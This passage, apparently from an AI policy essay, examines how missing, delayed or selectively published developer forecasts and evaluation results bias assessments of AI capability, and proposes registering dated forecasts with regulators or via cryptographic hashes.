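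Pairs of forecasts and results can be missing for different reasons, which can bias the record in different directions. A company that keeps its forecasts private can wait for the results, then publish only the forecasts that make it look accurate or cautious. When a company holds back a model because it is alarmingly capable, the record loses a large positive d. When it cancels a disappointing model, the record loses an overestimate, and the remaining forecasts look less cautious than the full set was. An outsider who knows only that some models were never released can't tell which effect is larger.

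Results may also come late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety report, although the company said it had completed its tests before release and that the report was "forthcoming". Even if a delay hides nothing, it leaves outsiders with no result to compare with a forecast when people begin using the model. Published results can also be hard to interpret. Google's report on Argon runs to 217 pages, but thezvi complains that it includes scores readers can't interpret and switches between two older models in its comparisons so that Argon always wins.

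According to Epoch AI, some respondents to the AI 2025 survey thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores would bring scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting what companies would publish, so their forecasts were lower than if they had forecast what models could do. Part of the 20-point miss on Cybench may therefore come from underestimating how open companies would be.

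An analyst who knows how many forecast-result pairs are missing can calculate upper and lower limits for the share of results that exceeded their forecasts. If a developer made twelve forecasts and published results for nine, two of which exceeded the forecast, the true share is between 2/12 and 5/12, or 17% and 42%. Without knowing the total of twelve, the analyst would report 2/9, or 22%, and could not tell how far off that figure might be.

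### Registering forecasts with a regulator

The obvious remedy is for developers to give someone else dated forecasts before the results exist. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes something similar. In 2024, sixteen companies committed to assess their models' risks before and during training, as appropriate. Belfield suggests that before a major training run they should tell the public or their home governments what capability they expect and whether the model will approach a risk threshold.

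The proposal also covers facts such as the expected computing power, the training dates and a description of the data. These would make a low forecast easier to challenge early. If a company announced its largest training run ever and predicted almost no gain in capability, a regulator could ask why before training began. The check would work less well for gains from reinforcement learning and better scaffolds, which can't be seen from the size of a training run.

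Companies may object that publishing a forecast would let competitors learn how good the company's next model will be and when it will arrive. Belfield takes this seriously and would let companies give sensitive details only to governments. That protects the companies, but outsiders still couldn't test the forecasts. Publishing forecasts after a delay would avoid much of the problem, because a forecast has little commercial value once the model has been on sale for a year.

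Belfield also argues that the burden would be small because companies should already have this information. That seems right for computing power and dates, but it is less certain for capability forecasts, now that Anthropic's policy no longer requires predictions about named tests. Some developers would have to start making forecasts to register them, which would itself be a benefit.

A developer could prove the date of a secret forecast without a regulator by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who later receives the text can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The developer would need to add random characters to the text before hashing it, or a rival could guess the forecast by trying likely numbers. But a hash doesn't show how many other forecasts the developer made. The developer could publish hashes of five forecasts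 and later reveal only the one that looked best, so someone still has to keep a complete list.

A registry's list of forecasts matters more than its date stamps for testing whether forecasts are conservative. Each entry should state the form of the forecast, the conditions under which it can be fairly compared with a result, and when that result is due. If no result appears by then, the registry should record why, such as a canceled model or an abandoned test suite. An analyst could then score each missing result both as if the forecast had been conservative and as if it had not, as with OpenAI's persuasion category.

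Registration alone does not make a developer run the test or publish the score. Outside testers can supply some of the results. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to Anthropic. If such an institute also held the forecasts, it could calculate d without waiting for the developer to publish. It would still need the developer's cooperation to elicit the model's full ability, and the developer could still decide which models to hand over.

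Registering forecasts could also make them worse. A company that expects a regulator to compare its forecasts with results might pad them, or word them so loosely that no result could contradict them. Asking for probabilities on fixed tests would limit the vagueness.

This could begin without a new institution. Each of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports could include a page of numerical forecasts for the next report, alongside scores for the previous forecasts. If the page were voluntary, the company would still decide what to include. But if Anthropic had started with its 2024 estimates and re-tested Claude 3 Opus three months later, there would now be at least one developer forecast that could be compared with a result to show whether it was too high or too low.
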